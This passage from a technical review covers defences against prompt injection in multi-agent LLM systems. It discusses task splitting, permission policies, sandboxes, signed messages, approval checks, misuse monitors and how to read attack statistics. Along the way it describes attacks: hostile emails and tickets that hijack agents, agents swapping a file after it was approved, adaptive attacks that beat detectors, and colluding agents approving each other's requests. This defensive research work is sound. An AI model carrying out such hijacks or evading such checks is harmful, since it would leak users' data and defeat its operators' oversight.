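The defences against outsiders show each agent as little as possible, to limit what a hijacked agent can leak or misuse. But this can also hide the information an agent needs to recognise a harmful task. In the Dual LLM pattern, for example, the privileged agent can send a message without seeing whether it contains a summary or a threat.

A designer can avoid much of this conflict by considering who wrote the text. Protecting against injection requires hiding text written by outsiders, while recognising a malicious user mostly requires seeing the user's own request, which an outsider can't change. In multi-CaMeL, the orchestrator could include the original request in its message to every sub-agent, and the message would still contain only trusted text.

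A sub-agent that sees the whole request could leak any private details in it if the sub-agent also reads hostile web pages. It might also try to do the whole job instead of its own part. The benefit of showing it the whole request would probably vary by task, since in the mesh results, seeing the whole goal seemed to help with browser tasks but not with code.

The conflict is harder to avoid when the harm is in the data, as with the document containing passwords. No agent should be able to both read the document and send it. A separate checker with no tools could see both the document and the proposed action, and return only "allow" or "block". Hostile text might cause the checker to allow a bad action or block a good one, but it couldn't make the checker start a new action. The checker should therefore only be able to block actions that the other controls already permit.

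### Checking before and after the division

The simplest remedy is to judge the whole request before an orchestrator divides it. In the browser tests, GPT-4o refused 75 of 100 harmful requests at the start when it worked alone, but only 40 as an orchestrator with two specialists, and that team did something harmful in 58 tasks. If a developer had first given each request to GPT-4o as a single agent and stopped whenever it refused, about 25 requests would have reached the team. This estimate assumes that GPT-4o would refuse the same requests again, and Hagag and colleagues didn't test this check.

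Giving out larger subtasks may also help. Ding and colleagues varied subtask size across 80 tasks. Their orchestrator refused five tasks when each subtask could take at most two steps, and 15 when it had to describe the whole job as one subtask of up to 20 steps. Even with the largest subtasks, it did not refuse the other 65. Ding and colleagues think writing a complete plan makes the risk easier to see. That can't be the full explanation, because GPT-4o still refused 82% of browser requests when it gave a single executor one action at a time.

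A second check during the work is useful because some harm appears only once the work has begun. Ding and colleagues report that Claude models working alone nearly always refused at the first step or not at all, so developers shouldn't rely on an agent to reconsider halfway through. On 50 especially difficult tasks, instructing the same models to identify and refuse harmful actions reduced harm from 100% to 50% for Claude 4.5 Opus and from 98% to 84% for Sonnet. Nobody knows whether the instruction would also help a sub-agent that sees only one step.

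Another option is a monitor, a separate model that reads the conversation and flags suspicious actions. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested monitors on about 6,200 artificial transcripts, some containing harmful tasks that a user had divided into steps. With false alarms allowed on up to 10% of harmless conversations, a monitor that assessed the agent's latest action using the full history caught 94% of the divided tasks, while one that was given only the latest message caught 78%. The first monitor also caught nearly all the prompt injections. Monitors that checked the requests for harmful intent, rather than assessing the agent's actions, did little better than chance on injections.

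The timing of warnings was worse. When the tasks were divided, monitors that judged actions gave their first warning between the agent's first harmful step and its completing the goal in only 33% to 50% of cases. Most of the other warnings came too early, during harmless preparation. Early warnings can prevent harm, but they also interrupt legitimate work that begins the same way. On most models, these monitors also flagged 28% to 48% of conversations in which the agent had refused at the first harmful step.

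A 10% false-alarm rate would make a monitor hard to use where misuse is rare. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful and the monitor catches 94% of those, fewer than one in 100 of its alarms would be correct. Pramod and colleagues also didn't design these transcripts to evade the monitors, whereas a determined attacker would try to evade them.

A monitor that reads one conversation at a time can't catch a harmful task split across several conversations. *Magnet* (2026) proposes tracking what each user has gradually enabled the system to produce, instead of looking for bad intent in each session. Kothamasu and colleagues point out that attackers could respond by using several accounts, or by using a different company's model for each step so that no single provider would see the whole task.

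## Which controls have to accompany the split?

Splitting a task across agents limits an attacker only if software outside the models enforces the split. An agent told that its job is to read tickets can still send email if it has the email tool. Controls can enforce the split at different points, from the credentials an agent starts with to the approval of its final action.

### What instructions achieve

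Permissions enforced by software outside the agent determine what happens when it attempts an action, regardless of what it has read, whereas a prompt instruction only changes what it is likely to attempt.

Security instructions are still worth writing. In *Securing Multi-Agent Systems*, Roshan and Nagesh (2026) at Google added about 500 tokens of security guidelines to every sub-agent of a coding assistant. The failure rate fell from 19.48% to 2.60% in more than 150 single-message attacks, and from 75.00% (24 failures) to 46.88% (15 failures) in 32 attacks spread over several messages. Once direct requests stopped working, attackers succeeded by presenting a harmful request as ordinary coding work. The guidelines add almost no overhead and made attacks slower, but they failed in nearly half of the multi-message attacks, so they can't be the only protection for a powerful tool.

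Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested a narrower instruction on three recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. Jing told the models to require explicit approval before any dangerous action and had them judge 150 cases five times each. Jing reports that they permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations, but counts a request for approval as permission because an agent working alone might approve its own request. A model that asked for approval had followed the instruction, so the figure overstates how often the models ignored it. Their inconsistency is better evidence against relying on them. Even with the randomness setting at zero, they gave the same answer all five times in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases, depending on the model.

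### A separate identity for each agent

If all the agents in a system log in with one account, a server can't identify which of them sent a request, so it can't enforce a rule that bars the ticket agent from requesting refunds. Giving each agent its own identity and credential lets the server enforce that rule. It also lets administrators see which agent did what and shut one down without stopping the others.

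In December 2025, OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, released a list for agents. Resilient Cyber's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* summarises the list's advice on identity, which includes limiting permissions to a task and a period of time. A credential that expires in a few minutes is less useful to a thief than a permanent one, but software can do a lot of damage in that time, so the task limit matters too. The attackers in the Amazon AgentCore case stole temporary credentials that still gave them access to every other agent in the account and region.

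It is safer if the agent never holds the credential. Clinton describes how Anthropic does this in remote sessions of Claude Cowork, its assistant for office work. The agent runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted access to files and networks. It sends requests through a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox, which adds the real credential. An attacker who takes over the agent can't copy the credential and use it elsewhere. They can still send requests through the proxy while they control the agent, so something also has to check what each request would do.

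Identity becomes harder to manage when an agent acts for a person. Anthropic's agents either have their own single-purpose account or use the account of an employee who is present and accountable for the result. Clinton warns against letting an agent use someone's permissions in systems that person isn't watching. ServiceNow's agents did this when they ran with an administrator's permissions while reading an attacker's ticket.

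### Delegation that can only narrow authority

An agent that hands part of a task to another should pass on no more authority than it received. Let *G*(*i*) be the set of actions that agent *i* may take or pass on for the current task, and let *N* be the actions needed for the part it hands over. The sub-agent *j* should receive a grant that satisfies

*G*(*j*) ⊆ *G*(*i*) ∩ *N*.

Further handovers can then only shrink the set of permissions. An orchestrator may pass on the right to issue a refund without having the refund tool itself, so a hijacked orchestrator can't call the tool directly. It can still misdirect an agent that has the tool, but only within the permissions granted.

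This rule fails when one agent sends another a request without a grant and the receiving agent acts on its own standing permissions. The incident-response agent at Anthropic had no permission to write code, so it asked an agent that did for a fix. The first agent passed on no credential, so a limit on what it could delegate would not have applied. The receiving agent has to refuse any request that comes without a grant and stay within any grant it receives.

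Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* proposes checking every action against the agent's identity, its authorised task and the sensitive resources that any agent on the task has already used. Earlier actions can only reduce what the agents are allowed to do next. For example, once one agent has opened a confidential file, the software could stop all agents on that task from posting publicly. This would prevent them from combining their permissions to leak the file, but it would also block some legitimate work. Cloudflare acknowledges that existing tools handle a single step of delegation better than a chain of many steps.

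### Permission checks at every tool call

Least privilege is hard to apply to an agent because nobody knows beforehand exactly which actions a task will need. One answer is to let the permissions change during the task, with ordinary software controlling how they change. Shi, He and colleagues (2025) built such a system, *Progent*, which sits between an agent and its tools and checks every call against a policy.

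A Progent policy is a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids one tool, sets conditions on the values passed to it, and specifies the response to a blocked call, such as stopping the agent, asking the user or returning an error. Rules that forbid a call take priority over rules that allow it, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the jobs listed in an email from Alice. The email asks for a summary of recent mail, posted to the user's Slack account. By the time the agent is ready to post, the policy might contain these rules:

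```
allow search_emails   when sender == "alice@example.com"
allow read_emails     when recent == 20
allow get_slack_info
allow send_slack_msg  when to == "alice"
```

A language model writes the policy and proposes changes to it as the agent works.

1. From the user's request, the model writes a policy that allows the agent only to find Alice's email.
2. After the agent reads the email, the model proposes adding the other three tools. This expands the policy, so it needs approval.
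3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the model restricts messages to that name. This narrows the policy, so Progent applies it automatically.
4. One of the recent emails tells the agent to forward the inbox to a stranger. If this fools the model into proposing the email-sending tool, the change is an expansion and again needs approval.

Progent doesn't rely on the model to say which kind of change it is proposing. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, a change to *P*′ may take effect automatically only if

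*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

A check by an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a logical statement can be true, prevents the set of allowed calls from growing between approvals, even if an attacker controls the model that writes the policy.

With GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, Progent reduced attack success on the AgentDojo benchmark from 39.9% to 1.0% with little effect on utility. On Agent Security Bench, it reduced attack success from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still worked used tools whose names and descriptions resembled those of legitimate ones, and hand-written rules stopped them all.

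These results don't measure the solver's protection, because Shi and colleagues represented a careless user by approving every expansion automatically, so the solver never prevented one. The low rates show that GPT-4o usually wrote sensible policies. Keeping the initial policy unchanged throughout each task already reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, it was zero. Only 6% of updates were expansions, which suggests that review needn't be constant.

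*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that hostile tool results could lead Progent to loosen its own restrictions, and that its guarantees depend on correct policies. The solver resolves the first objection only if somebody reviews the expansions carefully. It doesn't resolve the second, because a policy can be too broad from the start and never expand. The Slack rule above limits the recipient but not the content, so a hostile email could still change the summary.

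Shi and colleagues also tested a team of one coordinator and six specialists. Progent stopped more than 95% of the attacks that had succeeded without it, but it applied one policy to the whole team. A split made for security needs a separate policy for each agent, which is possible, but Shi and colleagues did not test this.

### Authenticated messages

A digital signature lets software check who sent a message and whether anyone altered it on the way. The sender's software signs the message with a secret key, and the receiver's software checks the signature with a matching public key. This prevents an outsider or another agent from posing as the orchestrator. OWASP lists this risk as insecure communication between agents, which Microsoft describes as faking, intercepting or manipulating messages because of weak checks.

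A message can carry a valid signature even when an attacker has influenced its sender. If hostile text takes over the database agent, that agent's software still signs the resulting message with the correct key, and the signature check succeeds. In the applicant-data attack by Peters-Gill and colleagues, every message came from the agent that appeared to send it, so signatures would have changed nothing. A provenance record attached to the message could help by showing that part of it came from the database, but the receiving software has to use that record, for example by keeping that text out of the next agent's instructions.

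In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy tested four controls together in a system of six agents that analysed financial documents. The controls were signed messages with provenance, filters at every boundary between agents, tool permissions enforced for each role, and a monitor for unusual patterns of messages. The tests used 50 attack texts for each of 14 attack routes, which fell into four groups: user input, tool results, messages between agents, and manipulation of the orchestrator's decisions.

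| Controls | User input | Tool results | Messages between agents | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Filters | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Tool permissions | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Monitor | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Paul and Nandy report that the four controls together reduced injection success from 31.2% to 4.2%. Weighting the last row by the number of routes in each group gives about 3.2%, so one of the published figures must be wrong or averaged differently. The difference doesn't affect the broad result.

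The effect credited to signing is a bigger problem. Paul and Nandy attribute the 91% fall in attacks through messages to the attacker's inability to forge signatures. But these attacks include a compromised agent putting instructions in its own output, which it could sign without forging anything. The filters inspected every message between agents for instructions, yet attacks through those messages succeeded as often as before. Judging by how the two controls work, the filters should have helped more than signing. Perhaps the test's fake messages weren't signed with valid keys, or the provenance check did more than the description suggests, but we can't tell from the paper.

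Tool permissions stopped attempts to use tools outside an agent's role, but many other attacks still worked. For example, an attacker can corrupt a compliance agent's verdict without giving the agent a new tool.

The test set also limits the conclusions these numbers support. The three models tested dated from 2024, and the success rate given for each route is the highest among them. Some attack texts were revised to get past the agents' instructions, but none was designed to get past the four controls. Paul and Nandy reported a 2.3% false-alarm rate for the filter and about 225 milliseconds of added delay per task, but not how many legitimate tasks the protected system completed. The study gives some support for combining controls, but little reason to trust the exact effect it credits to each one.

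### Separate memory and sandboxes

Separate permissions and signed messages offer little protection if any agent can write notes that all the others read. Each agent should therefore have its own memory, and an agent that reads text from strangers should start each task with an empty one. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) treats poisoned memory as a separate risk. Even with separate memories, hostile text can still pass between agents in an ordinary handoff.

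A sandbox limits what an agent's programs can do to the computer they run on. This matters most for agents that run code, because the code may change files or contact other machines without a separate tool call that a policy could check. Jing provides the best measurement of this control, as part of a design based on separation of duties, the accounting rule that nobody should both propose and approve a sensitive transaction.

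In this design, a planner proposes an action, and a policy gate written in ordinary code allows it, refuses it or asks a person to decide. An executor carries out approved actions, and an auditor later reviews the records. The planner can submit either a command or a form with fixed fields, such as the operation and the file's full path. The form is easier to check because a command can refer to the same file in many ways.

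Jing tested eight versions on 313 cases. The table shows results for 54 legitimate tasks and 117 dangerous commands disguised in ways that might get past the gate.

| Version | Dangerous commands permitted | Legitimate tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate that checks command text | 43.6% | 0% |
| Full design without a sandbox | 30.8% | 0% |
| Full design with a sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

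The sandbox accounts for all of the last improvement. It also caused the refusals of legitimate work, because the gate let agents write to a temporary folder and the sandbox did not. Jing therefore recommends giving the gate and the sandbox the same boundaries.

The 7.7% comes from a simplified model of the sandbox. When Jing ran 94 of the commands against the real one, 66 gave usable results and five of those had an effect, a rate of 7.6%. The close match is partly luck, since none of the five commands that worked was among the five that the simplified model had predicted. A direct comparison of runs with and without the real sandbox is more convincing. In 88 usable pairs of runs, switching the sandbox off allowed 45 commands that it had refused and blocked none that it had allowed. The sandbox prevented programs from writing outside their working folder, but one command still deleted a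 file on a different drive.

Jing wrote both the system and the tests, ran everything on one Windows computer, and fixed four faults that the same tests had exposed. An attacker who hadn't seen the tests might find other faults. The study also starts after an agent has proposed a dangerous action, so it doesn't measure how often hostile text would lead an agent to propose one. Nor does it cover colluding agents, which could defeat the separation by approving one another's requests. That risk is a good reason to make the gate ordinary software or a person.

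When a sandbox fails to prevent damage, backups can restore deleted files, but they can't undo a leak. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* reports advice to keep unalterable copies where the agent's credentials can't reach them.

### Limits on outbound connections

An attacker who has made an agent read private data still has to get that data out. Clinton calls a list of permitted destinations the strongest control against prompt injection. All traffic from the agent's environment goes through a proxy that the agent can't reconfigure and that rejects connections to any site not on the list.

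Splitting a task makes such lists more useful, because each agent can have its own. An agent that reads customer records may need no internet access, while an agent that researches products may need to visit thousands of sites. If the two can exchange free text, the records can leak through the web agent, as data did through the browser sub-agent in the attack on Google's Antigravity.

An attacker can also collect data through a permitted site, since they may have an account on the same code-hosting or messaging service that the company uses. In the ServiceNow attack, an agent copied the confidential text into a ticket that the attacker could read, so the text never left the system. Limiting destinations also doesn't stop an agent from deleting files or paying a false invoice. An email service is a single network destination however many people it can write to, so a separate rule has to limit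 the recipients.

### Approval of the exact action

Human approval can cover actions that are too harmful to automate and too varied for a fixed rule. It works badly if people see only an agent's explanation of what it is about to do. Sotiropoulos and colleagues include among their ten risks polished explanations that persuade people to approve harmful actions. Ordinary software should therefore take the tool, the recipient, the amount and any other details from the call itself and show them on the approval screen.

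The action that runs also has to be the one the person saw. Jing found that an early version of the system checked only the description of an approved action, so an agent could get approval for a harmless file and then replace it. In one set of tests, two of seven such swaps deleted a decoy file. The corrected system works as follows:

1. When the gate approves a file, it records a digest, a short code calculated from the file's exact contents.
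2. Just before running the file, the executor calculates the digest again and refuses to continue if it has changed.
3. The executor then marks the approval as used, so it can't authorise a second run.

None of the seven swaps worked after the fix. In the wider benchmark, the system blocked 61.3% of altered actions without the executor's check and 90.3% with it. Making approvals single-use increased the proportion of reuse attempts it blocked from 77.8% to 100%.

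These checks can't help if the person approves a bad action. Jing's benchmark had no real users, so it didn't measure how often that would happen. Jing's system treats silence as refusal, which at least stops an unattended agent from going ahead. If an agent doesn't need a tool, removing the tool avoids the need for an approval step. Clinton's default for an assistant that reads both email and the web is to let it draft messages but not send them automatically, and he recommends removing the delete command if deletion is the main worry.

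Splitting a task can also damage the record of who approved what. When eight processes wrote to Jing's log at once, 31.32% of the entries disappeared without raising an error. Making the processes take turns eliminated the loss, but each entry took about 4.5 times as long to write. Agents working in parallel could therefore lose entries that an investigator needs, through a fault that might never appear with a single agent.

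### Access approvals at ConductorOne

ConductorOne sells software that manages which employees can use which systems. Its *Splitting AI Agents to Contain Prompt Injection* describes how the company combines several of these controls in agents that approve or deny access requests. A wrong approval could expose a customer's whole network, and every request includes a reason typed by the requester.

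Quarantined agents read these reasons and other outside text. They have no tools for approving anything and usually return a choice from a fixed list. Privileged agents make the decisions using a fixed set of tools and never see the original text. Each privileged agent has its own identity in the company's product, with permissions that an administrator can review or revoke. The company logs tool calls, prompts and messages between agents, and passes failed tasks to a person after a time limit.

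A fully compromised quarantined agent can still choose the wrong item from the list, so ConductorOne's claim that it "has nowhere to go" is too strong. Sometimes the agent returns a written summary instead. ConductorOne calls this a cleaned-up version of the request, but it is written by the same agent that read the hostile text. The tools are also powerful, since an agent that reviews access may be able to change a task's policy as well as approve the task.

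ConductorOne says its customers can add rules, such as never approving contractors for production systems, as extra instructions on top of a prompt they can't change. Such a rule is only text unless ordinary software also checks the requester's status before granting access. ConductorOne's account includes no attack or utility measurements, so it is evidence that a company considers the design practical, but not of how well it works.

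### OWASP and NIST guidance

Auth0's *Access Control in the Era of AI Agents* quotes OWASP's advice to use several agents when parts of a job need different levels of access, and to give each agent only the privileges it needs. The same OWASP entry also recommends enforcing security controls independently of the model.

OWASP's (2025) list of agent risks covers most of the failures described here, including misused tools, abused identities, poisoned memory and faults that spread from one agent to the next. Its last entry is agents that misbehave without an outside attacker. Enforced permissions limit these agents too, because the permissions apply regardless of why an agent makes a request. The list is useful for checking whether a design has missed a kind of risk, but it doesn't measure how much each control helps.

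The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has offered less so far. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a project on many of the same controls, including delegation, records of where data came from and limits on the damage after an injection. They asked the public how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions are hard to predict, and how an agent could prove it is authorised to take a particular action. The paper names existing standards that might help, such as OAuth, which lets one program act for a user with limited permissions. The paper excludes outside agents from untrusted sources, which are often the hardest to control.

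NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* says the project has released a summary of the comments and is still asking for more. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term a September 2026 executive order requires US agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence".) A separate project will adapt NIST's general catalogue of security controls to SI systems. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, updated in October 2026, lists multi-agent systems as a proposed use case, but its only draft outline covers predictive models. Developers can apply NIST's general rules on access and separation of duties now, but NIST hasn't finished any guidance written for multi-agent systems.

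### The controls in the support system

In the online shop's support system, these controls would accompany the restricted handoff, where the ticket agent passes on only a category and an order number. Suppose a customer asks for a refund on order 1042, which cost £40.

1. The ticket agent starts in a new sandbox with an empty memory, no internet access and no credential that works on the shop's other servers. It reads the ticket and returns "refund" and "1042".
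2. Ordinary software checks that the order belongs to the customer who was logged in. It then gives each of the other agents a signed grant that covers this order and expires in five minutes.
3. The software takes the price and the customer's address from the order database, and uses them to set the rules for the records, refund and email agents.
4. If a refund is above a limit set by the shop, an employee sees the order number, amount and destination, and approves that payment once.

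The rules might look like this, with each agent receiving only the line for its own tool:

```
allow read_record   when order == 1042
allow issue_refund  when order == 1042 and amount <= 40
allow send_email    when to == "customer@example.com" and template == "refund"
```

If hidden instructions make the ticket agent run a program from an attachment, the program finds no shared key and can't contact the refund service. The refund agent rejects any order without a signed grant. The signature doesn't help with a wrongly labelled ticket, because the message is genuine and only the category is wrong. The shop still needs its rule for when a refund is due, such as checking that the returned item has arrived and hasn't already been refunded.

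Limiting the records agent's access to a single order also limits the damage a customer can do with a delivery note. A hostile note might take over the agent, but the agent reads it only while handling that customer's order, when it can't open anyone else's record. This protection disappears if an employee asks for a report on all of last week's orders, because one agent would then read the hostile note alongside the other customers' data. For that job, the shop could use the map-reduce pattern, with a separate worker for each record.

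## How can one tell whether a particular split is worth having?

A split is worth having if it prevents more harm than a simpler change would and the owner can accept its drawbacks. Often the simpler change is to take a tool away from a single agent. Most published tests can't show whether a split meets this standard, because they compare a divided system only with a single unprotected agent that has every tool, and the two differ in several ways.

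### Four versions of one system

A fair test runs the same model on the same tasks in four versions of the system. The first is a single agent with all the tools, and the second is a single agent with only the tools its tasks need. The third divides the tools among agents that exchange free text. The fourth is the full design, which adds to the split controls such as restricted handoffs and separate credentials.

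| Versions compared | What a difference between them shows |
|---|---|
| One agent with all the tools; one agent with fewer | How much of the risk came from tools the agent didn't need |
| One agent with all the tools; the split alone | Whether dividing the work helps without further controls |
| One agent with fewer tools; the split alone | Whether dividing the work does more than removing tools |
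| The split alone; the split with its controls | How much of the protection comes from the controls |

If a control can also protect a single agent, the test needs a fifth version, a single agent with that control. Otherwise, the split will get credit for the control's effect. Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026), in *LivePI*, attacked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on a real computer with test accounts for email, chat and a cryptocurrency wallet. With GPT-5.3-Codex and no added defence, 27.2% of 169 attacks succeeded. None succeeded after they added a filter on incoming text and a policy check before each tool call. In ordinary work, the checks sent eight of 899 tool calls to a person and blocked one. They wrote the policy for these attacks, so it might do worse against others, but a split of the same assistant would have to beat that result.

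Cheng and Tsao came closest to the full comparison with their email assistant. They ran 649 attacks on each of these versions:

| Version | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| One agent that can read and send email | 649 |
| One agent that first puts each email into a fixed form | 92 |
| Two agents, without the form | 2 |
| Two agents, with the form | 0 |

Dividing the tools clearly did more than the form, while the last two attacks could easily have failed by chance. But the first row shows 649 because Cheng and Tsao kept only the attacks that had worked on the single agent, 2.83% of the 22,899 they started with. Some of those would probably have failed on a second try even without a defence.

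Cheng and Tsao also left a single agent with fewer tools out of their comparison. Every attack tried to send an email, while the user's task was to summarise email. One agent without the sending tool could have done that task and would have stopped all 649 attacks. The split is useful only if the assistant also has to send messages. Cheng and Tsao didn't report how many legitimate tasks any version completed.

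Tests on single agents suggest that removing tools is a strong alternative to splitting the task. AgentDojo includes a tool filter, in which a model chooses the tools for a task before the agent reads any outside text. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026), this filter cut attack success to 6.5% with no loss of utility. *VeriGrey* (2026) tested a tool filter on Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. The filter stopped many attacks and the agent still produced a patch every time, but attackers could achieve five of their goals.

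Researchers have understandable reasons for omitting versions. A paper that introduces a defence only has to compare it with an undefended agent to show that it has an effect. Each extra version means more work, especially if they have to adapt the attacks to it.

### What the interaction between agents contributes

*SoK*, the September 2026 review by Yang and colleagues, distinguishes four cases to help work out whether a weakness has anything to do with having several agents. The online shop can illustrate them.

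| Kind of weakness | Example in the shop | What happens without the interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited from a single agent | A ticket tricks the ticket agent into choosing the wrong category | The agent still chooses the wrong category |
| Amplified by interaction | Hostile text in shared notes spoils the answers to later tickets | The text spoils only one answer |
| Created by combination | One agent reads customer records and another emails them out | The leak stops |
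| Defined only among several agents | Two agents that should approve large refunds independently copy each other | There is no independence left to test |

To apply the test, a developer removes one interaction, keeps everything else the same and reruns the attacks. If the developer cuts a handoff entirely, the attack may fail only because the whole system has stopped working. Replacing the message with a clean one in the same format avoids this problem. For the two approving agents, the developer has to keep both and change how they interact, for example by hiding each agent's reasons from the other.

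Rearranging the agents won't fix an inherited weakness, but removing or narrowing one handoff between them may fix a weakness created by combining them.

Few studies compare a multi-agent system with a single agent. Of the 44 evaluations and benchmarks that Yang and colleagues examined, 21 measured weaknesses that a single agent could also have, but only six of those also tested a single agent. An overlapping group of 36 measured effects with no single-agent equivalent, and 12 of those varied the interaction being studied. Most of this literature therefore shows that attacks work on systems with several agents, but not that having several agents made a difference.

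Attack success rates can also mislead, because studies count different things. If one of five agents obeys an attacker, the rate is 20% per agent but 100% per run. Splitting a task increases the number of agents and messages, so the rate per agent or per message can fall even if the user suffers just as much harm. A comparison should count the runs in which the harm occurred.

Yang and colleagues also ask whether a defence closes every route from the attacker's text to the harm. The shop's restricted handoff blocks instructions in tickets, but a delivery note in a customer record can still bypass it. A test that attacked only through tickets would miss this. Even after an attack is stopped, hostile text may remain in an agent's memory, or a stolen credential may still be in use. Yang and colleagues found that researchers test recovery less directly than prevention.

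### Attacks that adapt to the defence

Each version also needs to be tested against attacks designed to defeat it. The adaptive attacks mentioned earlier, from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), defeated 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Spotlighting, which marks outside text so that the model can tell it apart from instructions, had let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's standard attacks but failed against more than 95% of the new ones. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%.

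Most of these attacks came from software that repeatedly proposes hostile texts, scores how well each one works and uses the best to write the next batch. More than 500 people also competed to break the defences by hand. Where Nasr and colleagues compared the two methods, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the people, as a group, succeeded in all of them.

All 12 defences relied on a model to resist hostile text or a detector to recognise it. A split has the same weakness if its safety depends on the second agent noticing a suspicious summary. The defences' failure shows that a near-zero attack success rate against fixed attacks is weak evidence of security. It doesn't show that a typed handoff or CaMeL would fail, because none of the 12 separated privileges.

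In a follow-up, *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) included some designs with stronger separation. They gave a model six rounds to improve each attack, telling it only how often the attack had worked. Even this modest effort raised attack success against PIGuard, an injection detector, from zero to 28.0% with GPT-4o-mini as the agent. CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defences overall, but it reduced utility the most on four of the five models.

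### How to read a zero

Suppose a test ends with no successful attacks in 949 trials, as Peters-Gill and colleagues found for multi-CaMeL with each of their models. If every trial has the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − *p*)⁹⁴⁹. Setting this equal to 5% and solving gives:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/949) ≈ 0.32%

A system that fails once in about 320 attempts would still get a perfect score in one test out of 20. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives roughly this failure rate. Peters-Gill and colleagues used a slightly more cautious method and put the upper limit on the failure rate at 0.4%.

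Small rates add up when an attacker can keep trying. The chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If an attacker sends the shop 20 hostile tickets a day, they make 1,000 attempts in 50 days.

| Attempts | True rate 0.3% | True rate 0.03% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 26% | 3% |
| 500 | 78% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 26% |

The true rate could also be zero, so the 95% is close to the worst case consistent with the test results. Ruling out a rate as low as 0.03% would take about 10,000 trials without a success.

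The 0.4% limit is optimistic because the 949 trials are not independent. They combine 97 user tasks with 35 attack goals, all in AgentDojo's standard wording, and according to *SecOPD* (2026), 560 of the trials come from the simulated office. *GRAD* (2026) cautions against counting several attacks on one user task as independent tasks. If we treat only the 97 tasks as independent, the upper limit rises to about 3%. Neither limit applies to attacks unlike those tested.

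Repeated attempts may not be independent either. Suppose one company in 300 has a system that always falls for a certain attack and the rest never do. The average success rate is 0.33%, but an attacker who fails at one company gains nothing by trying again there, and soon succeeds by trying many others. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) treats these as separate cases for this reason. Retrying can also work when a single system's responses vary by chance. In a small test by Qiao and colleagues, a prompt that had failed in all five trials against a team of agents succeeded in three of five trials when they repeated it up to 15 times. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends choosing the number of attempts in advance and reporting success both per attempt and in total.

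An attack success rate of zero can also mean that the agent did nothing. In tests for *Render Before Reading* (2026), no attack on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded under its default instructions, but the records showed that it often put off financial actions when details were missing, so the researchers had to tell it to act without asking for clarification. A tester should therefore check that the hostile text reached the agent and that the agent was still doing its job.

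Sometimes an attack success rate of zero follows from the design and doesn't depend on which attacks were sampled. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) points out that if an agent doesn't have the tool an attack needs, the attack fails however the attacker words it. The same reasoning applies to a handoff between agents that can carry only a category and an order number. Tests of such designs mainly look for mistakes in the software that enforces these limits, and a few well-chosen tests can be more useful than thousands of standard attacks.

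### Weighing the costs

A split may limit the damage from attacks without making them fail more often, so the fair measure of its benefit is the expected loss. Suppose the shop receives 100 hostile tickets a year and 1% of them succeed. With a single agent, a successful attack exposes customer records and costs £20,000, while with the split it costs one wrongly paid refund of £40. The split therefore saves £19,960 a year on average, even though the attack success rate is the same.

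Suppose the shop handles 50,000 tickets a year and the split system completes 10% fewer of them. If staff finish those 5,000 tickets at £3 each, that alone costs £15,000, so the split is worth having only if its other costs come to less than about £5,000. If the shop could avoid most of the same loss by letting the single agent open only the record of the customer who wrote the ticket, the split would be worth having only if its total cost were less than the small loss that remained.

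Splitting a task also requires extra calls to the model, which roughly doubled the price of fixing a bug with Twin Agent, and somebody has to design the handoffs. CaMeL needs a full description of what each tool returns, because its privileged model writes code to handle the results before seeing any of them. Peters-Gill and colleagues regard this as a modest, one-time job for each set of tools, though the descriptions will need updating whenever a tool changes.

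Splitting a task adds connections between agents, and these need continued auditing because a mistake in any of them can undo the design. Four agents that can all message one another have 12 one-way connections, while an orchestrator with three sub-agents has six. Even a single agent can have a faulty connection. Zhao and colleagues found that instructions posted in group chats succeeded every time with all five models they tested. The software that connected the chats to the agent, OpenClaw, had labelled strangers' messages as coming from the user.

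### Whether better models make splitting less important

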